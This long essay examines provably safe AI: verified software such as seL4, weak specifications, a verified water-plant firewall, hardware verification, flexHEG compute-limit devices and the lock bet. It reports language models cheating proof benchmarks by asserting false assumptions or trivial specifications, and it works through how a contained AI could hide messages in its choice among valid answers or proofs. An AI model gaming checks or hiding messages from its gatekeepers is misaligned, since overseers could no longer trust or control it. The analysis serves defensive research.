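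Researchers are now moving from exercises to real systems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to seL4's proofs, and Tegmark said in November 2025 that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. He said it would be the first verified messaging app, which implies the work was unfinished. Benchmark scores don't help much in predicting when it will be finished.

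AI is already helping with proofs, without superintelligence. Dickson could reply that he had already granted this, but it matters more for software than he allows. Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proofs specific to seL4, so AI that took over most of the proving would take over most of the labour. In biology, most of the labour is probably in the specification, so these results barely weaken his argument there.

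### Proving a specification and choosing the right one

The success rates all measure how well an AI can satisfy a specification it is given, not whether the specification is the right one.

Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and an AI can easily prove that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and the proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

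Bursuc and colleagues found real cases like this when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what the original author meant. Weak specifications appeared in all three languages. Many in Rust came from faulty translation, while some in Lean were already weak in the original source. Bad specifications are probably less common overall than in this sample, because weak ones are easier to satisfy and so appear more often among the successes.

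The poor translations are also some evidence for Dickson, because language models produced them. Translating an existing specification into another language is easier than writing one from an informal description, yet the models of 2025 still got it wrong fairly often. Bursuc and colleagues had a second model check each translation, but it missed some bad ones.

The researchers also had to stop the models from cheating. One trick was to insert a statement telling the checker to assume something false, from which anything follows. Another was to replace the requirement with one that is always true. A program can detect such tricks, and the researchers prevented the models from editing the specification. That rule is essential if untrusted AI is to write proofs, but it means that an AI that finds a mistake in the specification has to report it to a person, who has to understand it. During the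 first stage of the seL4 proof, the developers made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, many of them to correct mistakes that the attempted proof had revealed.

Ammann suggests using AI to find gaps in specifications by generating surprising consequences. For the sorting program, such a tool could show the programmer the version that returns an empty list, and the programmer could judge whether it is acceptable. This seems a promising use of AI, because the programmer only has to recognize a mistake. It works less well when nobody reviewing the results knows enough to do so.

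### A firewall in front of a water plant

A verified firewall of the kind that Dalrymple proposed shows what a good software proof can and can't do. Suppose a water plant has two pumps that keep up the pressure in a town's pipes, and a device that adds chlorine. Operators control them over the internet. The firewall sits between the internet and the plant's controllers, and it may forward a message only under these rules:

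1. The message carries a valid digital signature from an account on the list of operators.
2. It contains exactly one command, which is to read a sensor, start a pump, stop a pump or set the chlorine dose.
3. Any chlorine dose is between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre.

Let *A*(*m*) mean that message *m* satisfies all three. The safety property is that, for every possible sequence of incoming messages, the firewall forwards only messages that satisfy *A*(*m*). A firewall that blocks everything would also have this property, so the engineers also prove that their firewall forwards every message that satisfies *A*(*m*).

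Together these prevent an attacker without an account from installing new software on the controllers, crashing them with a malformed message or setting the dose to 40 milligrams, no matter how clever the attack is or which AI devised it. With an ordinary firewall, the defenders would have to hope that nobody finds a bug in its code before they do.

Suppose an attacker tricks an operator into revealing the login details, and the account signs whatever its user sends. The attacker sends a command to stop the first pump and then another to stop the second. Both messages have a valid signature and a permitted command, so *A*(*m*) is true of both. The firewall forwards them and the town loses its water pressure. Both theorems still hold, and the second guarantees that the attack gets through, because the rules refer to the account and not to the person using it.

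The engineers could add a rule that at least one pump must keep running. The firewall would then need data on which pumps are running, and one of them may have broken down since the last sensor reading. The proof would have to cover a world model of the plant as well as the messages, with the same difficulties of measurement and delay as for a power grid.

Even with that rule, the attacker could lower the chlorine from 3 milligrams to 1 on a day when the incoming water is unusually dirty. To block this, the firewall would need a model of how much chlorine the water requires. The engineers could instead require a second operator to approve important commands. This would not require a chemical model, but it would slow the response to an emergency and fail if the attacker stole two accounts.

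The interface can fail as well. Suppose the controllers treat a line break as the end of a command, but the firewall doesn't. The firewall could then approve a message as a single request to read a sensor with a strange name, and the controllers would receive it as two commands, much like the hidden request in Verdi. The engineers can prevent this by having the firewall rewrite each approved command in a fixed format before sending it on. They also have to make sure there is no other route into the plant. Little Bird's attackers came in through a USB port, and a network firewall would not have stopped them.

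Dickson notes that engineers used formal verification to check the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other four fifths. Nobody knows the proportion for the water plant, and an attacker would choose whichever route the proof does not cover.

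### Could verification end the contest with attackers?

Ammann argues that AI for finding bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas verified software has no such bugs to find. She thinks verified software could therefore "plausibly allow us to exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

When defenders fix one bug, attackers look for the next, and AI can speed up both sides. A proof removes every bug that would violate the specification, including undiscovered ones, so attackers gain nothing by searching harder for them. The record of the seL4 microkernel's verified code is about the best available evidence that this works.

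But attackers can target the proof's assumptions. They can steal an account, exploit the timing of an operation, tamper with a chip or look for a mistake in the specification. Some of these attacks are harder and more expensive than exploiting a software bug, so forcing attackers to use them improves security. Others, such as tricking an operator, are cheap. "Entirely" is therefore too strong, even if all software had a proof.

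That world is also far away. Bursuc and colleagues write that only a tiny fraction of all software has been formally verified. Replacing a system of ten million lines with verified software at Klein and colleagues' lower price of $127 per line would cost about $1.3 billion and take more than 9,000 person-years. The real cost would probably be higher, since larger systems have more interacting parts and seL4's developers designed their kernel from the start to be easy to verify.

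Verification costs continue after the replacement, because each change to the code can break the proof. On seL4, a small optimization that took a day to write took another two or three days to verify, and one large optimization took about five months. AI could greatly reduce these costs. If it cut them by 99%, replacing the ten million lines would cost about $13 million, which many operators of critical systems could afford. No result so far comes close to showing such a reduction on a system of that size, but the models are improving too fast to rule it out.

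Even if proofs were easy to produce, most old programs would still lack a formal specification to prove them against. Ammann suggests that AI could infer one from the code and its tests, but old code contains bugs alongside its intended behaviour. Bash, a program that millions of computers use to run commands, had a serious security hole for 25 years before anyone noticed. An AI inferring a specification from Bash's code could have treated the hole as intended behaviour, and a new version proved to match that specification would have preserved it. Someone has to decide which behaviour to keep, and other programs may depend on the parts that look like mistakes.

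It takes less work to leave the old code as it is and isolate it. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing drone-coordination software, unchanged, on the seL4 kernel inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program apart from the rest of the real one. The kernel controlled everything that went in or out. The software then carried out a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included real hardware.

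Containment works well when the thing worth protecting is outside the container, as Little Bird's flight controls were. It does little for a hospital whose patient records are inside an old database program, because an attacker who exploits a bug in that program can read the records without leaving the container. The hospital would need to verify the database program, or at least move the decision about who may read which record into a smaller program it can verify.

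Organizations can also choose what to replace first. DARPA blames a significant share of successful attacks on faulty parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form the program can use. A parser is often small, its task is easy to specify, and every outside attacker has to go through it, so replacing it adds far more security per line than replacing the rest of a ten-million-line system. But AI has already made it easier to find holes in old software, and attackers have more time to search the old code each month it stays in use.

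## Verified hardware and physical devices

A proof about software assumes that the computer behaves as the proof's model describes, and seL4's developers list this as an unproved assumption. Advocates of provable safety want to extend proofs to the hardware. They hope this will protect software and give rival countries trustworthy chips for checking whether the others are keeping an agreement about AI.

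Suppose a country promises not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its AI chips contain a counter that halts training at the limit. A rival who relies on the counter has to believe that the design is correct and that no sequence of instructions can turn the counter back. The rival also has to believe that the factory built the chip to that design, without defects or hidden additions, and that the chip can withstand an owner who attacks it with a laser or a sudden change in voltage. A mathematical proof can establish the claim about the design, but the claims about the factory and the attacker concern a physical object and need other kinds of evidence.

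### What chip makers prove

Chip designers have a strong reason to use formal verification because a circuit is almost impossible to fix after it ships. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* pointed to a hardware verification system that M. J. C. Gordon published at Cambridge in 1983. The commenter added that Intel gave academic researchers large grants for formal methods in the 1990s, after its Pentium processor turned out to make division errors. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic solvers to check chip designs.

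Testing can't cover every input to a circuit that divides 64-bit numbers, because two such numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. In 2023, engineers reported that they had proved such a circuit correct by splitting the problem into parts. The proof took seven and a half hours to run.

The same technique doesn't work for a whole processor. Solvers of this kind search through the states that a circuit can reach, and each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. A circuit with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chip makers therefore prove that smaller parts of a design are correct and simulate the rest, using random inputs and cases that engineers choose. Even the claim that a design is correct usually rests on both proofs and tests.

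Omohundro expects AI to change this. A chip's designers already have informal reasons for thinking it works, and he thinks an AI could turn those reasons into a proof without searching every state. Proofs of the parts could then serve as premises in a proof of the whole. It wouldn't matter much if some proofs took a month to find, since engineers need to find each one only once.

This seems plausible for the proofs, but the specification is a separate problem. Arithmetic defines the right answer for a divider, but nobody has a similarly short statement of everything a processor must never do. Omohundro himself cites Sinkclose, a serious security flaw in AMD chips going back to 2006 that became public in 2024, so a chip can evidently calculate correctly for years and still be insecure. Designers may do better with small components that have one job. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled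 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on small processors inside its AI chips.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* would apply even to a perfect design. He imagines a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it can't produce harmful DNA. Anyone can check the logic, but they would also have to confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with every wire and transistor matching the design and no added backdoor. They might need to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces, and giving inspectors that much access would create security risks. An online chatbot would be even harder for its users to check, because they can't see the machine it runs on.

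Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that supports his point. An attacker adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, and running a rare instruction repeatedly charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. The capacitor isn't in the design, so a proof about the design can't rule it out, and ordinary tests probably won't run the instruction often enough to reveal it.

Cryptographic attestation answers part of Dickson's question. The manufacturer puts a secret key in protected memory inside the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a record of the software its owner loads. Together with detailed logs, these signatures give an auditor hard-to-fake evidence that a particular machine ran that software. The chatbot user could check such a signature over the internet. But the signature would be just as valid if the chip contained the extra capacitor, and an attacker who extracted the key could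 make any machine look like the trusted one.

The auditor therefore still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protected area that holds the key, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes. But Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026) write in *KingsGuard* that flaws in the code inside these protected areas and in the underlying hardware undermine their guarantees.

Tamper evidence helps detect physical interference after the chip leaves the factory. Inspectors can use seals and cameras, as they do with nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure with a conductive mesh in its walls. The mesh's exact electrical properties generate the device's secret key, so cutting through it changes those properties and destroys the key.

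Enclosures like these already protect some specialized chips. IBM and the company Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is hard to estimate.

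AI chips are also harder to enclose. They give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, which has to escape the enclosure, and they often fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Frequent repairs give an attacker an excuse to open the enclosure.

Inspectors can also scan chips at random and compare them with a published design. If somebody has altered a share *p* of the chips, and a scan always reveals the change, the chance that *n* scans miss every altered chip is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% altered, 300 scans have a 5% chance of missing them all. But if somebody altered just ten chips out of 100,000, 300 scans would miss them all 97% of the time.

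The strength of Dickson's objection therefore depends on how many machines an attacker needs to alter. A country breaking a limit on computing would have to alter thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding some of them, so a treaty can work without the complete accuracy that Dickson doubts is possible. But a single altered DNA machine could be enough to make a virus, and random inspection offers little protection against one machine. In both cases, he is right that the proof is not enough without physical checks.

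### Physical effects outside the model

A chip can match its design exactly and still violate a property that engineers have proved. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Suppose engineers prove from the circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. If the program repeatedly changes cells 1 and 3, on either side, the electrical disturbance can change cell 2 even though the program never writes to it.

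The logic of the proof is correct, but its model treats the cells as independent, so it is not a sound overapproximation.

Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for more ambitious proofs. He says that most DRAM memory chips are vulnerable, that denser chips are more so, and that attackers have found ways around the existing fixes. He would model the chip's electromagnetism and materials, prove which access patterns are dangerous, and translate programs into versions that never produce those patterns.

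It might be enough to use a cruder model, which assumes that a cell may change whenever a program has accessed its neighbours more than *N* times since the chip last refreshed it. The chip could then block access before the count reaches *N*. But engineers would have to get *N* from measurements, and a value that is safe for one generation of memory may be too high for the next. They also have to know that the effect exists before they can include it in the model.

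An attacker can briefly disturb a chip's power supply while it checks a signature, which may make it accept software it should reject. To counter this, designers can have the chip repeat the check several times. Attackers can also infer secrets from how much power a calculation uses. Designers can add each known physical effect to their models or develop a defence against it, but nobody can show that the list of effects is complete. This limits what proofs about hardware can guarantee, but the limit is modest for many purposes, because a proof still forces attackers to find a physical effect when a simple design error might otherwise have been enough.

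Rowhammer also bears on one of Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments that proof is the only path to safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. But the theorem only implies that a violation is consistent with the axioms, and it may be impossible on the actual machine. With Rowhammer, attackers can violate even a property that has a proof, because the chip doesn't satisfy the axioms.

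### From provably compliant hardware to flexHEG

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan includes AI chips that will not run unproven code. They call such devices provably compliant hardware and compare its built-in rules to the laws of physics, because software could not break either. Sensors would monitor changes in temperature, pressure and electric fields, and the device would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

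They would like a proof that such sensors detect every physically possible attack, but leave this to future research. They also admit that if a device disables itself whenever somebody attacks it, an attacker who only wants to put it out of action can easily do so.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a more practical version of the idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure nobody could credibly evade them. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report on the technology. Ammann and Dalrymple co-wrote the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), with Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. The third part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers international security.

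A flexHEG device adds a small guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor monitors how the owner uses the chip and checks this against agreed rules, while the enclosure protects the chip and processor from tampering. If countries only want to verify each other's conduct, the enclosure just has to reveal tampering afterwards. If they also want to stop a country that openly abandons the agreement, the enclosure has to destroy the chip, for instance with a voltage surge, before anyone can bypass the rules.

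Such devices could help rivals who would both accept a limit but don't trust each other to keep it. Neither wants the other's inspectors reading its code. Within one country, a cloud company might do the checking, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival countries would find an intermediary they all trust with that much access to their AI programmes. The guarantee processor would do the checking instead, inspecting the work locally and releasing only a signed statement that the owner had kept the limit.

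The owner must also be able to trust the device. Dalrymple (davidad) includes this in the definition of a flexHEG, which must not help anyone violate the confidentiality or integrity of the owner's work. To make this credible, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and letting outsiders check random chips against it. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one can't decide the result.

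Any change to the rules would need signatures from several parties. If five countries take part and a change needs four signatures, no country can impose a rule by itself, but any two can block a change, including an urgent security fix. The countries could also require each chip to receive a new licence every few months, so that an owner couldn't keep it running under old rules forever.

Petrie and Aarne make a much weaker claim than the one from 2023. They want to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, rather than impossible, with help from intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. Engineers might well prove that a small guarantee processor follows its specification, but the enclosure's security would still depend on how well it withstands attacks by experts.

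### How a device could show that a limit was kept

Petrie and Aarne work through a design for counting operations across many chips. Each chip has an interlock, a component through which all data must pass on its way in or out. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Operators switch every chip off and on again to erase stored data. Each interlock gives its chip a new identification number and sets the count to zero.
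2. While the chip works, the interlock counts its operations, for instance by using the chip's performance counters.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log of all the chips that may have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the device adds up the counts and signs a certificate that the total is below 10²⁶.

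Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which adds up to 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

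A rival can check the signature on the certificate and learn that the total was below the limit. The certificate doesn't have to contain the program, the training data or the model. But the rival has to trust that the interlock counted correctly and that nobody has stolen the signing key.

An owner could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" training run as if it were ordinary data. The interlock would therefore record a fingerprint of everything that enters. An auditor could later confirm that the data came from humans, but the owner would have to show the auditor the data. Or the rules could require proof that the data had existed for three months before the run. This would slow the cheating but not prevent it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations by repeated restarts would then take at least 30 months.

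If the interlock can't measure what happens inside the chip, it could count every chip as always running at full speed. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the count would reach 10²⁶ operations after about eleven and a half days. This bound is sound, but an owner whose chips were idle half the time would lose half the permitted computing. More accurate measurements would recover some of it but would require trusting more components.

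A computing limit suits this method because a machine can count operations. But the count only roughly indicates what an AI can do, and other promises would be harder to check. Petrie and Aarne hope that later devices could detect whether an owner is using reinforcement learning or has run safety evaluations properly, but they treat this as a research problem.

Cryptography is another option, and it requires no trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation has a certain property without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* favours this approach but acknowledges that the amount of computation it requires is the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that such proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, and his suggestion that the parties instead run the checks on a neutral computer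 cluster they both trust. That would be easier to build, but the parties would first have to agree on the cluster.

### What exists, and who remains outside

Some components of flexHEG already exist. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption. They also mentioned two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software to credibly record how a model was trained. Nvidia had released an early version of protected computing that worked on a single machine, but had not claimed it could resist sophisticated physical attacks.

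Petrie and Aarne wanted complete devices by 2027, in time for the large data centres companies were planning, and estimated that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still treats flexHEG as a proposal and quotes a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research programme to develop the missing tools. Published work so far describes useful parts and detailed designs, but no complete device running in a data centre, so the 2027 target looks out of reach.

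Existing chips are a further obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the full mechanism would mostly go into new chips, while old ones would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but attackers could more easily separate them from the chip.

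A fairly small stock of old chips could be enough to break the agreement. If 10,000 unmonitored chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. In practice they would be slower, but a violator could wait. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore starts from a threshold, the amount of computing that makes a violation possible, and requires verification of everything above it. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Whether these could also produce a violation is an open question, which would matter more if the limit were lower.

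Countries that never join can use chips they already own, smuggle others in or build their own, all without tampering with anything. Advocates can point out that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so these companies could refuse to sell any without guarantees. This would put pressure on countries that depend on imports, but it would also give them another reason to develop their own chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already trying to catch up.

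A participating state that helped design the device could leave a weakness in the enclosure that only its own experts know how to exploit, or add a hidden way to sabotage a rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that such flaws may be very hard to rule out. FlexHEG is most promising for countries that want an agreement and mainly lack a way to check it. It won't make anyone want one, and how much an agreement would reduce the total risk depends on who joins.

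### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a provably unpickable lock, which would be a much smaller test of provable hardware. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick the lock. Goldhaber accepted. In the final terms, Hatfield-Dodds stakes $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000.

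The bet has two deadlines. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless a mechanical lock design has been formally verified, the verification covers mechanical picking, and somebody has made at least three consistent physical copies. Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, but agreed after Hatfield-Dodds explained that a lock might break during a picking attempt.

If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if there are credible attempts and all fail. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must be able to study the lock in advance. If there are no credible attempts, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on. They chose Raymond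 Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, to settle disputes, and he said he would probably defer to a majority vote of his team.

Most of the discussion was about what counts as picking. One commenter imagined a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts. Another asked about custom tools that do something mechanically surprising, and joked about a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. The proof can cover only the attacks included in its definition of picking. Writing a safety specification for an AI involves the same problem, but here it is on a scale where people can see all the parts.

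Omohundro suggested making the proof easier by changing the lock's design. In an ordinary lock, the same part senses the key's shape and checks whether it is right, so a lockpicker can learn about the correct key from how that part responds. He would separate the two functions so that the part an attacker can reach contains no information about the correct key. If this worked, a proof could cover many lockpicking tools at once without listing them.

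The bet remains open as of early October 2026. In a later note to Hatfield-Dodds, the writer, apparently Goldhaber, put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had. He didn't concede, since he wasn't sure how much AI alone might speed up the work. At these odds Goldhaber breaks even with a one-in-eleven chance of winning, about 9%, so by his own estimate the bet may have become only slightly unfavourable.

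If nobody builds the lock by the end of 2026, Hatfield-Dodds will have been right that the agenda was slow to produce physical demonstrations. But this would be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because nobody would have tested it. A verified design that nobody could manufacture consistently would be more informative, since it would show how hard it is to make physical objects match a proof.

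The most damaging result for advocates would be someone picking a verified lock, especially by using a physical effect that the model left out. A lock has few parts and familiar physics, so a failure there would raise serious doubts about proofs for more complicated devices. Still, a single failure could be the designer's fault, and a better design might withstand the attack.

If experts tried hard to break the locks and failed, Goldhaber would have the kind of evidence that sceptics asked for, a proof about a physical object that withstood attacks by people who wanted to discredit it. But this evidence would cover only three small locks and the attacks people thought of by the end of 2027. It wouldn't show that an enclosure around an AI chip could resist a state with lasers and years to prepare, or that anyone could write a comparable specification for a DNA laboratory.

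## Whether many narrow guarantees add up to general safety

A verified lock protects one door, and a proof about a grid controller covers one grid. Ammann accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but she thinks people could get fairly wide protection from narrow guarantees by producing a great many of them. Her argument has four steps:

1. Each application is narrow. An AI system manages one electricity grid or one supply chain, with its own world model and safety specification.
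2. The workflow that produces the applications is general. In every domain, experts write the model and the specification with help from AI, a powerful AI proposes solutions, and a verifier checks them.
3. Many valuable domains already have the scientific understanding that the workflow needs, "more than you might think at first sight".
4. People can therefore repeat the workflow in one domain after another, and the applications will have a wide reach together even though each is narrow.

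The second step is right in outline, but the hardest part of the workflow, building a world model, has to start afresh in each domain, even if a power grid and a supply chain can share a proof checker. Little of what HASH learned from its interviews about pharmaceutical supply chains would help anyone model a water plant.

Ammann expects AI to speed up the modelling. Much like today's coding assistants, it would suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples. She cites WorldCoder, an early system that writes its model of an environment as a program. She adds that people can reuse a finished world model and specification with each new generation of AI, which spreads the work of building them over many uses. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how quickly anyone could repeat the workflow. ARIA planned to try it in several industries but cancelled that stage before it began.

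Ben Goldhaber, who accepted the bet on the lock, has a similar plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with him and Ammann, he calls it an "oil spot strategy". People would start with infrastructure and software, where modelling is easiest, and spread to harder areas as better AI makes them tractable, perhaps even to human interactions. He says he is very uncertain whether this is possible.

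The argument also needs two premises that the four steps leave out. The guarantees must still hold when the applications run side by side, and people must choose these applications over a general AI without a guarantee.

### Comprehensive AI services

The idea that many bounded systems could replace a single general one is older than guaranteed safe AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) challenged the assumption that very advanced AI would be an agent with its own goals. He expected AI to provide services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Developing a new service is also a service, and once AI can do that, the collection can grow to cover any task people want done. He called the result comprehensive AI services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*,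 he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover parts of it. When a request falls on a tile, the system passes it to that service. When it falls in a gap, a system that specializes in training other systems develops a new service to fill it. If that fails, AI research systems that are slower and need more resources search for new architectures, training methods and data.

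Goldhaber sees guaranteed safe AI as a way to carry out some of Drexler's ideas, with general-purpose AI creating narrow solutions for well-mapped parts of the world. Ammann's workflow would then be the service that develops new services. But Drexler's approach covers a wide range of tasks because it doesn't require proofs. In his main example, machine translation, a good system may need to know a lot about chemistry and history, but its task stays bounded because developers train and optimize it only to translate. As Drexler points out, nobody has to write a formal specification of translation at any stage.

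Ammann's applications need a formal specification, so they can't include translation. Drexler's argument for broad coverage doesn't by itself support her fourth step, because many of the tasks he includes are ones nobody knows how to specify. Drexler relies on other safeguards, such as limiting the information and computing power each service gets, testing components separately, and having independently developed systems criticize each other's proposals. These are sensible, but they provide evidence of safety rather than proof.

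Developers have also built more general systems than he expected. He thought it implausible that training one system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. The same model still rarely does both, but a single language model now converses, writes programs and proves theorems.

Drexler admits there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Interacting services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and people might deliberately build systems that pursue open-ended goals such as making money. He thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others prevent it, and he hopes strong AI-based security services will exist by then.

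### Proving that there is only one answer

The gatekeeper doesn't need to trust the AI because it checks the proof that comes with each solution. A single general AI in a secure container could therefore do many narrow jobs, such as scheduling power stations and planning deliveries. But if many solutions are acceptable, the AI can hide a message in its choice among them.

Suppose an AI has to assign each of 100 electric cars to one of eight charging slots. There are 8¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or 2³⁰⁰. If all of them meet the specification, the AI's choice can carry 300 bits, which is enough for about 37 characters of text, such as a password or an instruction to another AI.

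Ammann's remedy is a proof that the solution is unique. The operators could apply it by asking for the cheapest timetable and adding a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI could then only submit that timetable or decline, which limits its choice to one bit. The timetable would still contain a lot of information, but the operators' question, not the AI, would determine it. Ammann would sometimes accept a looser cap. If the operators allowed 1,023 timetables, the AI would have 1,024 choices, including declining, and its choice could carry 10 bits.

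Requiring a unique solution makes the proof harder. Checking that a timetable follows the rules may take only a few hundred simple steps, but proving that it is the cheapest means ruling out all the others. Some problems have a structure that makes this easy. Suppose two power stations must produce 90 megawatts between them, and their hourly costs are *x*² and 2*y*² pounds at outputs of *x* and *y* megawatts. The total is lowest when one more megawatt would cost the same at either station, so 2*x* = 4*y*, which gives 60 and 30 megawatts. Because both costs rise increasingly steeply, no other division is as cheap, and a gatekeeper can confirm this with a little algebra. The gatekeeper would also have to round the answer, because an AI that could choose the seventh decimal place could hide a message there.

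Most creative work has no unique solution:

| Task | Is there only one correct answer? |
|---|---|
| Factor a whole number into primes | Yes, apart from the order of the factors |
| Decide whether a statement follows from given axioms | Yes |
| Divide output between power stations with steadily steepening costs | Yes, after rounding |
| Schedule car charging | Only with a cost target and a rule for ties, and the proof may be hard |
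| Write a program that meets a specification | No, since countless different programs behave identically |
| Design a bridge or a drug | No, unless people can define and prove a single best design |
| Translate a letter | No, and nobody has a formal specification |

Software is therefore an awkward case. Formal verification works best there, but a program of any substantial length gives the AI thousands of free choices, such as variable names and the order of independent steps. Operators could convert every program to a standard form that removes some of these choices, but the rest would still amount to far more than one bit.

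A provable statement has many different proofs, so an AI could also hide information in its choice of proof. The gatekeeper should therefore check the proof inside the container and release only the answer. This would prevent outsiders from auditing the proofs independently, which Ammann claims as one of the benefits of the approach. Outsiders could instead agree on the checker beforehand or run their own checkers inside the container.

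Even an AI limited to one bit per answer could send 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, by choosing which of 1,000 questions to decline. If people can distinguish 1,000 possible arrival times, each answer can carry about 10 more bits, unless the gatekeeper releases all answers at fixed times. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* noted that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number over a year, so operators would need separate limits for different periods. The commenter would allow each AI a separate limit only with proof that the AIs can't coordinate. This matters for Ammann's fourth step because thousands of applications might use copies of the same model. However, many of the recipients would be machines, and a hidden message can't manipulate a charger that only follows a timetable.

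A unique answer can still be harmful if people asked the wrong question. For example, the cheapest timetable that meets the specification might start every car at the same moment.

### Two valid proofs and a failing grid

Suppose an AI controller runs a grid with a rated power of 10,000 megawatts. As in the earlier grid example, the frequency is guaranteed to stay above 49.5 hertz as long as supply and demand differ by at most 5% of rated power, or 500 megawatts. A separate company uses AI to charge 100,000 electric cars at 10 kilowatts each. Its engineers have proved that no battery will overheat or charge beyond full.

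Electricity gets cheaper at midnight, and the company's system starts charging all the cars at once. Demand jumps by 1,000 megawatts, which is 10% of the rated power. The batteries stay cool, as the engineers proved. The grid proof is still mathematically valid, but its assumption is now false. The frequency can fall to about 49.3 hertz before the backup controller restores the balance.

Neither system has violated its specification, and nobody has attacked either one. An engineer who examined the chargers one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each uses only a millionth of the grid's rated power. Something similar happened in the Iberian blackout, when generators disconnected to protect their own equipment and together made the overvoltage worse.

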